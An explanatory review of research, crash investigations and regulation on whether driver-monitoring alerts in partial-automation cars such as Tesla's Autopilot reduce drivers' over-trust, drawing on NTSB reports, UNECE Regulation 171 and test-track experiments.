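# Do driver monitoring and alerts reduce over-trust in driver-assistance systems?

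## What driver monitoring is meant to correct, and how it works

Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise keep a car in its lane and control its speed and its distance from the car in front. The driver still has to watch the road the whole time and step in, often with no warning, when the system cannot handle a situation. Many drivers stop watching, so carmakers have added driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to infer from drivers' hands, heads or eyes whether they are engaged, and alert them when they appear not to be.

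SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, puts the important boundary between Levels 2 and 3, because up to Level 2 the human is driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals, while from Level 3 up the human is not driving as long as the feature is on. Partial automation is Level 2, where the system steers and controls speed at the same time.

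A built-in alert can get a driver's hands back on the wheel. It is less clear whether it also changes how much a driver trusts the car when they already believe, wrongly, that it can cope alone.

### Trust, over-trust and complacency

Psychologists and engineers worked on this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before it appeared in family cars. Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the vocabulary in 1997. They used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped.

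*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and lack of time also affect it. The paper defines over-trust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. For example, two drivers might both read their phones with the assistance switched on. One believes the car will brake for a stopped lorry, while the other doubts it but is bored and has an urgent message. Only the first over-trusts the car. A driver can also over-trust the car and still watch the road, perhaps to avoid annoying alerts.

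Over-trust is distinct from two related terms, automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its abilities warrant, even against contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its two usual forms as errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the automation raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from it. A driver who does not brake because the car has not braked commits an error of omission. Complacency is narrower and means checking an automated system less because it has seemed reliable.

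Over-trust is hard to correct partly because it can reinforce itself. People learn what automation can do by relying on it, but Lee and See point out that they check a highly trusted system less often, so their trust may keep growing even when the system makes occasional mistakes. A driver who is looking at a phone when the car drifts towards the lane line and recovers learns nothing from the event. Trust also takes time to adjust. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault reduced operators' trust most when it happened, then had a smaller effect that faded exponentially. An equation of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation. Early experience also matters, because trust stays higher when a system starts out reliable and gets worse than when it starts out unreliable and improves. Months of uneventful motorway driving give drivers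 a strong early impression of reliability.

Complacency depends on what else a person has to do. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost all of its failures. Operators who had other tasks and used highly reliable automation missed many more, and the pattern held when researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. In principle, a driver using partial automation has only one task, but using a phone adds a second.

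A driver who seldom checks on the system may be sensibly balancing the effort of checking against the rarity of failures, rather than making an error. Lee and See take this possibility seriously. Glancing at a message on an empty, straight road might be a reasonable risk, but only if the driver knows roughly how often the system fails and in what circumstances, which is hard to learn without looking. A missed failure can also do much more harm on the road than in a laboratory.

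Better engineering may not reduce over-trust. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes the rules under which many countries approve partial automation. The introduction to its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) warns that drivers are more likely to trust a better system to work every time and to supervise it less, even to the point of mistaking it for full automation.

### From sensor to lockout

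A safeguard is any built-in feature meant to keep the driver engaged or prevent misuse. Safeguards that react to the driver work in a series of steps, starting with a sensor.

The simplest kind of driver monitoring measures steering torque, the small turning force that a hand puts on the wheel. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3, the driver had to move the wheel before the car registered a hand, so a hand resting still did not count (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). The car had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot's monitoring did not use it at the time. Other cars have capacitive sensors, which detect touch rather than force, or cameras that track the eyes or head.

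Software then has to judge from the sensor's readings whether the driver is disengaged. Regulation 171 requires cars to monitor both hands and gaze. Drivers count as physically disengaged when they take their hands off the steering control, and as visually disengaged when their eyes, or their head if gaze can't be determined, point away from every area relevant to the driving task. The dashboard does not count as a relevant area. The regulation defines "driver disengagement" as the system's own determination that the driver cannot currently perceive, plan or intervene safely, so under this wording a lapse that the software misses is not disengagement.

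The software can also err the other way and flag a driver who is paying attention. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common reason why people neglect automation, and that designers often cause them by ignoring how rarely the condition being detected occurs. Suppose a driver is inattentive in 2% of the software's checks, and the software catches 90% of those lapses but also flags 5% of the attentive moments. Out of 1,000 checks, it would flag 18 real lapses and 49 attentive moments. Nearly three-quarters of the alerts would be false, which would give the driver some reason to treat them as a chore.

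The system then issues an attention reminder, an alert to touch the wheel or look at the road. Designers usually make the first reminder gentle to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into a swerve. If the driver doesn't respond, the reminder intensifies and the car may eventually slow down, a sequence called escalation. Escalation normally adds sound or vibration to the visual signal, because a driver looking elsewhere won't see a message on a screen.

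In the 2020 Model 3, the alert sequence had four phases. The first was silent and showed an icon of two grey hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a text asking for a slight turning force. In the second, the hands turned red, the light flashed faster and a short tone sounded. The third added another tone. In the fourth, a large pair of red hands filled the centre of the display, the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and the driver lost the steering feature for the rest of the drive. Mueller and colleagues observed that the car could skip the early or middle phases, depending on what the driver was doing and what was happening on the road.

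The original 2024 text of Regulation 171 sets outer limits on the timing. For a driver who looks away while travelling at more than 10 km/h and does not look back, those limits work out as follows.

| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then |
|---|---|
| 5 | Request eyes on the road, with a visual signal and normally a sound or vibration |
| 8 | Repeat the request with more intensity, always with sound or vibration |
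| 13 | Tell the driver to take over the steering, or the steering and the speed, at once |
| 18 | Begin the response for an unavailable driver, which brings the car to a stop |

At 100 km/h a car covers about 140 metres in five seconds and 500 metres in eighteen. The limits for taking hands off the wheel are looser. The first request must come after five seconds, or ten if the car can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, and the stronger one must follow within ten seconds. These figures may change, because GRVA, the UN working party responsible for the regulation, has since adopted draft amendments to the monitoring provisions.

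Alert timing varied a good deal among cars already on sale when the regulation appeared. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, timed the alerts in 14 systems. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes a Nissan system that combined sound and visual alerts about six seconds after the driver disengaged, but added a third kind, a pulse of the brakes, only after about 21 seconds. Seven systems did not combine two kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds.

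In the final stages of escalation, the car slows to a crawl or a standstill, in most systems while still keeping to its lane, and some cars place an emergency call. Slowing down makes a crash less severe if the driver has fallen ill or asleep, and it gives a driver who is ignoring the alerts a reason to respond. Mueller and colleagues think that alerts without physical consequences may fail with people who misuse the technology deliberately. After the slowdown, some cars impose a lockout, which denies the driver access to the assistance for the rest of the trip or for a set time. The 2020 Model 3 did so the first time a driver reached the fourth phase. Regulation 171 is more lenient, and requires a lockout for the rest of the trip only after prolonged inattention has triggered the stopping response more than once.

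No part of this chain measures what the driver believes. Mueller and colleagues say that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, and that a car can only infer engagement from behaviour. UNECE likewise acknowledges in its regulation that monitoring systems detect physical signs and cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

### What an alert can change, and how it can fail

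A safeguard might therefore succeed in three separate ways. It might get the driver to satisfy the monitor by producing the torque, touch or gaze that ends the alert. It might get the driver to attend to the road, noticing hazards and being ready to act on them. Or it might change what the driver believes the car can do. Alert counts and response times show only whether drivers satisfy the monitor. To assess attention, researchers need to measure where drivers look and how they react when something goes wrong. They can assess belief from what drivers predict the car will do, or from how drivers behave when nothing is monitoring them.

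Belief may be the hardest of these to change. In Lee and See's account, people adjust their trust in response to information about the automation: how well it has performed, how it works, and what its makers intended it for. A message to apply a slight turning force to the wheel contains none of this information. Drivers learn from it how to end the alert, but not that the car might fail to handle a stationary vehicle or a faded lane marking. An alert could still change belief indirectly, by getting drivers to look up often enough to catch the car making mistakes. But if the car makes few mistakes, drivers who look up will mostly see it doing well.

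A safeguard that kept an over-trusting driver's attention on the road would prevent crashes whatever the driver believed about the car, so over-trust may often not matter. It becomes important in four situations where the safeguard only weakly holds the driver's attention.

Driver monitoring can miss inattention. A driver absorbed in a phone call may rest a hand on the wheel heavily enough to register as engaged, and a daydreaming driver may face forwards with open eyes. Sensors also differ in quality. In IIHS's partial automation safeguards ratings, which used a protocol from March 2024, eight of the 14 systems scored "poor" for driver monitoring and none scored "good".

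The driver can also do just enough to stop an alert without resuming supervision of the road. This is easy because, under Regulation 171, the request for hands ends when the hands return to the wheel, and the request for eyes can end after a look at the road as short as 200 milliseconds, if the manufacturer judges that sufficient for the situation. Manufacturers must also have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away briefly, evidently because UNECE foresaw this problem. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers, after fairly brief exposure, developed a sense of when the next reminder would come, and their own title refers to the "windows of opportunity" between alerts.

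Expectation mismatch is a different kind of failure, caused by over-trust without any distraction. The driver sees the hazard but does not act in time because he or she expects the car to act. The driver's hands and eyes are where they should be, so the monitor detects no problem, and no improvement in eye-tracking will change that.

Finally, the driver can switch off whatever parts of the safeguard the car allows, or give the sensor a false sign of engagement. A driver who does this has usually understood the alert and decided that it is wrong or not worth the bother, so more alerts of the same kind are unlikely to persuade them.

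### The argument that design has limits

Kahn and colleagues examined automation bias in a November 2024 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, using cars, airliners and missile defence as examples. From the example of Tesla, they conclude that even system improvements aimed at automation bias "may have limited effectiveness in the face of a person's bias".

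Drivers tend to acquire assistance features incidentally, when they buy a newer car or receive an over-the-air update, and nobody tests them on what the features can do. They learn from experience instead, and studies suggest that experience alone can lead to misuse after only a few drives. At least one study found that people who start with a more capable system carry their trust over to others that may be less capable. By the time drivers encounter a new alert, they have therefore already formed beliefs about what the car can do. Examples include the driver in the first fatal US Autopilot crash, in 2016, who had ignored repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, and Jon McNeill, Tesla's president at the time. McNeill presumably had access to the manual, but after testing Autopilot shortly before that crash, he admitted in an email that he had missed motorway exits while absorbed in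 messages and calls.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because it comes from a single case study of one manufacturer. The improvements studied are the extra alerts and controls in Tesla's December 2023 recall, and Kahn and colleagues write that the efficacy of those changes is "not yet clear". The case therefore cannot show that design fails against bias, and they are right to say "may" in their conclusion. Even if drivers went on as before, weak design would explain it as well as stubborn belief would, because the update came without training, its written summary was optional reading, and users could decline some of the safety features.

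The report's aviation example supports the opposite conclusion. Airline pilots are highly trained and closely supervised, but Kahn and colleagues argue that poor interfaces still made automation bias more likely among them. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, many simultaneous warnings made it very hard for the crew to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. If bad design can create the bias even in well-prepared people, better design should be able to remove at least some of it.

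Kahn and colleagues recommend a qualification standard that would require drivers to show that they understand what a system can and cannot do. UNECE Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to provide free, accessible information about a system's limits. In the regulation's introduction, however, UNECE acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authorities can guarantee that drivers will read or understand this information, and it raises the similar possibility of reassessing drivers.

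Older research gives reason to doubt that qualification would be enough. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. They traced both problems to how people divide their attention. A driver could pass an exam on the limits of lane-centring and still divide attention badly an hour into a journey.

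Training may still reduce a bias that it doesn't prevent, and Lee and See describe some that helped. Air traffic controllers trusted a decision aid more appropriately after learning in which situations it was reliable, and pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft positions was imperfect divided their attention better between it and the raw data. Both groups had learned something specific about the automation's limits, which a general instruction to stay alert doesn't provide. Another experiment used no instruction. Participants in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks, and those who had to take over the monitoring by hand for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. The closest equivalent in a car is probably the lockout, which also returns the task to the human, but as a penalty and only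 after a long lapse.

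## 2016 to 2020: steering-wheel checks and the first fatal Autopilot crashes

Between 2016 and 2020, Tesla's Autopilot monitored driver engagement almost entirely by measuring the turning force drivers put on the steering wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them, examined three crashes from those years in which a driver died with Autopilot on. Investigators had data from the cars, which can show when a driver touched the wheel, when alerts appeared and whether anyone braked.

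### What the wheel could measure

Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, followed the lane whether or not anyone held the wheel, so the software used a small force on the wheel as a sign that the driver was still supervising. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) calls this a "surrogate means" of determining driver engagement.

Tesla used steering-wheel torque as a cheap proxy for driver attention. Electric power steering already measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel so that it can adjust its assistance, and a carmaker can reuse that signal without adding a camera or a touch sensor. Investigators listed models from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo that also relied on torque.

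NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reports that Tesla acknowledged to investigators that a light touch on the wheel sometimes fails to register. Even when a touch does register, it doesn't show where the driver is looking. By 2018, using the turn signal, the cruise control lever or a button on the wheel also counted as engagement and restarted the timer.

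How long the timer ran changed a great deal in these years.

| Software or rule | Time without detected torque before the first alert |
|---|---|
| Autopilot version 7.1, in use in May 2016 | 1 to 5 minutes above 45 mph; at lower speeds, no alert except on some curves |
| Autopilot version 8, from September 2016, on roads Tesla classed as "preferred" | 2 minutes above 45 mph, or 3 behind another vehicle; 10 minutes at 8 to 45 mph |
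| Autopilot in early 2020 | 10 seconds at 90 mph; 60 seconds at 25 mph |
| UNECE rule for lane-keeping systems at that time | 15 seconds |

Version 8 also added a lockout that disabled Autosteer after three warnings. Before that, a driver could restart the warning sequence any number of times by touching the wheel.

Tesla could probably have shortened the American intervals sooner, since it told the NTSB that its cars in Europe were designed to meet the UNECE timing. The long intervals also undercut Tesla's instruction in the owner's manual to keep hands on the wheel at all times, because the car let drivers take their hands off for minutes before warning them. Drivers who had never opened the manual would have learned from the car that they could take their hands off the wheel.

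### Williston, Florida, May 2016

A Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a divided highway near Williston when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. The lorry driver should have given way, and the NTSB put that failure first in its statement of probable cause. But each driver may have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other and respond. The Tesla driver did not brake or steer. The car did not brake either, because its systems were not designed to recognise crossing traffic.

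The trip had lasted 41 minutes, with Autopilot on for 37 of them. In that time the car detected torque on seven occasions, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and sounded its first chime six times, but never sounded the louder second chime. The driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact.

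He seems to have done the minimum the system required, holding the wheel mainly when prompted and then letting go. He received seven messages and touched the wheel seven times, for less than four seconds on average. The lockout that Tesla introduced four months later might well have stopped him, because a driver who behaved the same way would have lost Autosteer before the sixth chime. It would have been less effective against a driver who learned to respond promptly to the silent message, since by 2018 only audible alerts counted towards the lockout.

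Kahn and colleagues write that investigators found this driver had been watching a film and had ignored multiple alerts. The NTSB report supports neither claim and does not mention a film. Investigators recovered his phone, two laptops and several other devices and found no evidence that any was in use at the time, although damage made the results for the phone and one laptop inconclusive. They could not determine why he was inattentive. He was slow to respond to the visual message, which he may not have seen, but he always touched the wheel before the second chime. The NTSB's account is more reliable because it rests on the car's log and an examination of the devices. It is also more worrying, since a driver who ignores alerts will eventually trigger the final stages of escalation, and this driver never did.

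His beliefs about the car are harder to establish. The NTSB concluded that his pattern of use showed overreliance and a poor understanding of the system's limits. But it also wrote that he either did not know of the manual's guidance or did not heed it, and only the first would be a mistaken belief. A log also cannot show whether he was looking elsewhere or saw the trailer and waited for the car to brake, which would be expectation mismatch. Inattention is more likely, because ten seconds is a long time to watch a trailer across the road without touching the brake, but this is an inference from the lack of any reaction.

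### Mountain View, California, March 2018

The second driver was a software engineer at Apple, commuting in a Tesla Model X on a motorway he used several times a week. He was following another car at about 65 mph. Just under six seconds before the crash, Autosteer turned the car left into the gore, the paved triangle between a through lane and an exit lane. The car no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier, and the NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived if the authorities had repaired it in time.

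Autopilot had been on for the last 18 minutes 55 seconds of a trip of about 28 minutes. Over the whole trip, the car detected steering-wheel torque for roughly two-thirds of the time Autopilot was active and gave two visual alerts, one followed by a chime. It gave no alerts in the final 15 minutes. It detected no torque in about the last six seconds before impact, and the driver never braked or steered away. A strategy game was open in the foreground on his phone, and the phone's data use in the minutes before the crash was consistent with online play.

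The monitor simply missed his inattention. His hands came off the wheel several times in those last 15 minutes for more than ten seconds at a stretch, but he was following another vehicle at motorway speed, where the limit was three minutes. Even in the final minute the car detected torque 57% of the time. By that measure he was far more engaged than the driver at Williston, who scored about 1%, and he reacted no better. Shorter intervals would have produced more alerts, but perhaps not more attention, because it is possible to rest one hand on the wheel and play a game with the other. (Investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone.)

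He also knew about the steering fault that led to the fatal crash. His family and a friend told the NTSB that Autopilot had steered towards the same gore on numerous occasions. Four days before the crash, he texted the friend that it had almost made him hit the median "again this morning". The car's data for that day and for one in late February show that Autosteer pulled left in what appears to be the same area, and that he corrected it within two seconds, with his hands on the wheel. Phone logs show that the game was active during his commute on every working day that week, including the day he sent the text.

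He knew where the system failed and used that knowledge on at least two mornings, so the crash is hard to blame on ignorance of the system's limits. Specific knowledge of this kind helped the air traffic controllers and pilots in Lee and See's review. But it protects a driver only if he notices that he has reached the place where the car fails, and on the fifth morning of that week he apparently did not look up in time.

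### Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019

NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* concerns a crash very like the one at Williston. At 6:17 in the morning, a Tesla Model 3 hit an articulated lorry on US Highway 441, and one person died. According to the NTSB's Mountain View report, the lorry had come out of a farm's private driveway without stopping, and the car struck its trailer and passed underneath. Autopilot was on, and the car was doing 68 mph in a 55 mph zone. The system did not classify the lorry as a hazard, slow down or warn the driver, and he took no evasive action.

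The agency again blamed the car driver's inattention due to overreliance, along with the lorry driver's failure to give way. If that is right, the monitor failed to detect an inattentive driver, as at Mountain View. Expectation mismatch is also possible, as at Williston, because the absence of braking does not show whether the car's driver saw the trailer.

In either case, a hands-off alert is unlikely to have saved him. The critical events in this crash took less than ten seconds, and even the faster alert schedule of early 2020 allowed ten seconds without steering-wheel torque at 90 mph, so a timer that started when the lorry pulled out would have run out too late. Alerts could prevent such a crash only if earlier ones changed what the driver did between alerts.

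More than 34 roads and driveways joined the highway in the immediate five-mile area, although Tesla's instructions described Autosteer as designed for highways with no cross-traffic. Tesla's software still allowed drivers to use Autosteer wherever the car could detect lane markings. Both Florida crashes happened outside Autopilot's operational design domain, meaning the conditions it was designed for.

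### Knowing the rules

Kahn and colleagues quote an email in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, praised Autopilot's performance and described missing exits while absorbed in messages. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot", he wrote, adding in brackets, "I know, I know, not a recommended use".

McNeill knew the rule, and probably few people outside Tesla's engineering teams were better placed to learn why it existed. He attributed his lapse to comfort, which is consistent with complacency. A missed exit meant only a detour, and the car had stayed in its lane throughout, so the experience may even have strengthened his confidence.

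One email cannot show how common this is, or exactly what McNeill believed about the car. But it suggests that drivers can over-trust Autopilot even when they know the rules, as does the Mountain View crash. The driver's wife remembered that when he got the car, someone told him to keep his hands on the wheel while using Autopilot. He also watched videos about the system in his spare time.

Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, wrote in a statement attached to the report on the Williston crash that very few owners read the manual, and that those who do may forget it, disregard it or experiment to find the car's limits. He thought the name "Autopilot" made the problem worse, because airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when their autopilot is on, while the public may conclude that they can stop paying attention.

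### The recommendations and the replies

After the Williston crash, the NTSB concluded that steering torque was a poor proxy for driver engagement. Driving is a visual task, and a driver can touch the wheel without assessing the road, the traffic or what the automation is doing. Its 2017 report cited a different approach, Super Cruise in the 2018 Cadillac CT6, which used a small infrared camera on the steering column to track the driver's head position.

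The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find more effective ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and alert them when they aren't. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, to develop a way to verify that carmakers had built in such restrictions.

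By 2020 the NTSB was more direct, calling steering-wheel torque an "ineffective" measure of driver engagement and judging that Tesla's shorter warning intervals were still likely to be inadequate for most crashes. It cited an earlier NHTSA study in which drivers stayed more attentive when prompted after two seconds of disengagement than after seven. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA and SAE International write performance standards for driver monitoring, and that NHTSA require all new passenger vehicles with partial automation to meet them. It also asked NHTSA to determine whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse posed an unreasonable risk. Finally, it asked phone makers to disable distracting functions by default in moving vehicles, which would have blocked the game the Mountain View driver was playing, regardless of how much he trusted his car.

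The other five carmakers replied to the 2017 recommendations. Tesla had not formally replied when the NTSB published its Mountain View report more than two years later, although it had supplied information about its changes to the alerts. During the investigations, Tesla argued that limits on where the system could operate did not apply to partial automation, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It also said Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver remained attentive and ready to take control.

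Tesla also warned drivers about Autopilot's limitations, including more than 50 times in the Model X manual. Before enabling Autosteer for the first time, drivers had to acknowledge an on-screen notice that it did not make the car autonomous. Each time they switched Autopilot on, they saw a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. These warnings were more informative than a reminder to touch the wheel, because some described the roads and lane markings that the system could not handle.

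The argument correctly describes who is supposed to supervise the car. As a safety case, however, it assumes that warned drivers will stay attentive, which is the point in dispute, and Tesla had little evidence that they do. When investigators asked for any studies of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on, Tesla's lawyers answered that the company had no "data analysis on user habits". The NTSB called the result "a system designed to fail", because its safety depended on drivers always being attentive and knowing where they should use it.

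NHTSA opened a defect inquiry covering 43,781 Teslas after the Williston crash and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. It noted that braking systems of that period were not designed to handle crossing vehicles reliably. The NTSB later objected that NHTSA had described Autopilot's hands-on-wheel alerts without evaluating whether they kept drivers engaged, and had not measured how much drivers misused the system.

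NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to develop a method for verifying the restrictions, and that it would use its enforcement powers if it identified a defect trend. This was consistent with the Department of Transportation's stated preference for voluntary guidance over rules that might stifle innovation. The NTSB called the approach "misguided" because it meant waiting for problems to occur, and suggested that the Delray Beach crash might not have happened if NHTSA had acted after Williston. That is plausible, because the driver would have had to steer for himself if the car had prevented Autopilot from engaging on a road with cross-traffic. Such a restriction would not have helped the driver at Mountain View, who was on a motorway. NHTSA did not examine whether Autopilot kept such drivers engaged until its later crash review.

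## 2017 to 2024: experiments and surveys on why trust outlasts the alerts

The car logs from Williston and Delray Beach could not show whether either driver had seen the trailer ahead. To find out, researchers need a camera on the driver's face and an obstacle that appears on cue. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) used both on a test track to study how well people supervise a car that almost never makes a mistake.

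### The Volvo experiments

The 106 drivers all worked for Volvo Cars, though none developed driving automation or tested cars for a living. Each spent about half an hour in a Volvo XC90, following another XC90 that a robot drove at up to 70 km/h. Special software steered the test car and kept its distance almost perfectly. Then the lead car swerved around either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car, leaving the obstacle in full view about three seconds before the test car would reach it. Drivers could have spotted it earlier, from a bend 14 seconds away, before the lead car hid it again.

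In Experiment 1, 30 drivers received brief instructions and no reminders, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Only one driver had started to steer by the time it braked. More than a third had looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch during the drive, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The drivers had been instructed to supervise the car, but also told that it was designed to drive itself for the whole trip, which is unlikely to have encouraged them to watch the road.

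The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, because the car would not brake for it. They received more instruction and reminders to keep their eyes on the road. Half of those in Experiment 3 also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Experiment | Instruction | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two-page manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
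| 3 | 30-minute class | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| 3 | 30-minute class | Eyes | Car | 3 of 15 |
| 3 | 30-minute class | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| 3 | 30-minute class | Eyes and hands | Car | 5 of 15 |

In Experiment 2, a silent message appeared when a driver looked away for 3.4 seconds. After seven seconds, its icon turned red and the car gently slowed. A researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered these alerts by hand, so the results do not depend on the quality of an eye-tracking camera. Experiment 3 used similar timing but added sounds. Its hands-on-wheel message appeared after five seconds without hands on the wheel, and a sound played after ten.

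The reminders directed drivers' eyes to the road and their hands to the wheel. Nobody in Experiment 2 looked away for more than eight seconds. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders looked at the road ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers without them. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed. Holding the wheel did not noticeably help. Nine of the 30 drivers with hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, and seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision.

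After the drive, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Those who crashed gave an average rating of 6.24, compared with 3.84 for those who steered around the obstacle. Ratings were tightly clustered among the drivers who crashed (standard deviation 0.62) but varied widely among those who avoided the obstacle (2.09). With that much variation, some of the drivers who avoided it must also have rated their trust at 6 or 7.

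### Looking without acting

Drivers who trust a car usually also look away from the road more, so when one of them crashes, it is hard to tell whether trust or inattention caused it. The reminders in these experiments kept most drivers' eyes on the road, which made it possible to separate the effect of their expectations from that of inattention. All five drivers who hit the bag in Experiment 2 looked ahead throughout the last five seconds, so a cabin camera would have rated them attentive. One driver said they had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag".

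The evidence does not fully separate lapses of attention from mistaken beliefs. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle until the lead car swerved, although their eyes had been pointing towards it when it was visible from the bend. Victor and colleagues think these drivers were attending but predicted wrongly, which is expectation mismatch. They acknowledge that the cause could instead be inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view. In Experiment 3, 38% of the drivers who crashed also glanced away at some point in the final seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash.

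The trust ratings also have a weakness, because drivers gave them after the event. Those who had just driven into a rubbish bag without reacting may have said they trusted the car to explain why they didn't react. A rating taken a minute before the obstacle appeared would have been better evidence that trust caused the crash.

The 28% figure probably doesn't carry over to public roads. There was no other traffic, a safety driver was on board, and some participants said afterwards that hitting the target in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. Victor and colleagues also had no group that drove manually, so they could not measure how many people would have hit the bag without assistance. But the experiments show that a driver can look at the road, hold the wheel and still fail to act, since a few clear cases are enough to establish this.

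A driving-simulator experiment with a different design, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar gap. Drivers mostly looked at emerging hazards just as early with the automation on as when driving manually, but they began to brake or steer significantly later and came closer to a collision. Most of those driving manually acted before the hazard became urgent.

### What drivers learn from the alerts

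One way to deal with drivers who ignore reminders is to penalise them. In *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*, Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) gave 25 drivers a prototype that imposed consequences for failing to respond to alerts. Compliance rose substantially, and the researchers concluded that such a design can help drivers keep their attention on the road. However, Mueller and colleagues, in their study of Tesla drivers, cite this experiment as evidence that some people disengage for long enough, even on a closed track, to need a last resort such as an automatic slowdown.

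Drivers can respond to an alert to avoid a penalty while still believing that the car would drive perfectly well on its own, so high compliance is very weak evidence about what they believe.

Drivers also learn when to expect an alert, according to Mueller and colleagues, who cite Atwood, Guo and Blanco's *Evaluate driver response to active warning system in level-2 automated vehicles* (2019) for the finding. A driver who has learned the timing can look down for most of the permitted interval and look up just before the alert is due. Carmakers that count strong alerts would then see fewer of them and might conclude that drivers were becoming more attentive. The month-long road studies tested whether this happens in ordinary use.

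*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with Tesla users. One driver described sometimes forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone: "it will get mad at you, and beep, and then it'll kick you out". The driver had learned that they had to nudge the wheel, but nothing in the remark suggests that the beeping had made them doubt the car.

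### Names, advertising and first impressions

Drivers begin to form beliefs about a system before they first drive with it. In slides on an experiment about driver expectations, NHTSA separates direct sources of these beliefs, such as test drives and ownership, from indirect sources that come before any experience of the technology, such as news reports and blogs.

The system's name is an indirect source of trust, and researchers can isolate its effect. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, analysed a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers. Each driver heard two names chosen at random from Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist, without the brand, and said which activities would be safe while the system was on. For every activity, Autopilot produced the highest share of drivers who thought it safe. IIHS's *New studies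 highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, against 33% or fewer for each of the other names. For taking a nap, the shares were 6% for Autopilot and 3% for the other names.

People were randomly assigned the names they heard, so the differences must come from the names themselves or from what people already associated with them, as many would have heard of Tesla's Autopilot. The survey measures what a name suggests to the general public, few of whom had driven a car with partial automation, so it cannot show how much of that impression remains after a year of ownership. More than one company uses misleading terms. In *Drivers’ Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, an online sample of drivers rated how 13 common terms divide responsibility between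 driver and vehicle, and they understood several of the terms differently from their technical definitions.

The evidence on advertising is weaker. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes television commercials for Super Cruise in which drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song. The commercials accurately showed that Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, but they may also have suggested that the driver has nothing to do. IIHS thinks marketing probably contributed to owners' beliefs, but it did not compare owners who had seen the commercials with owners who had not.

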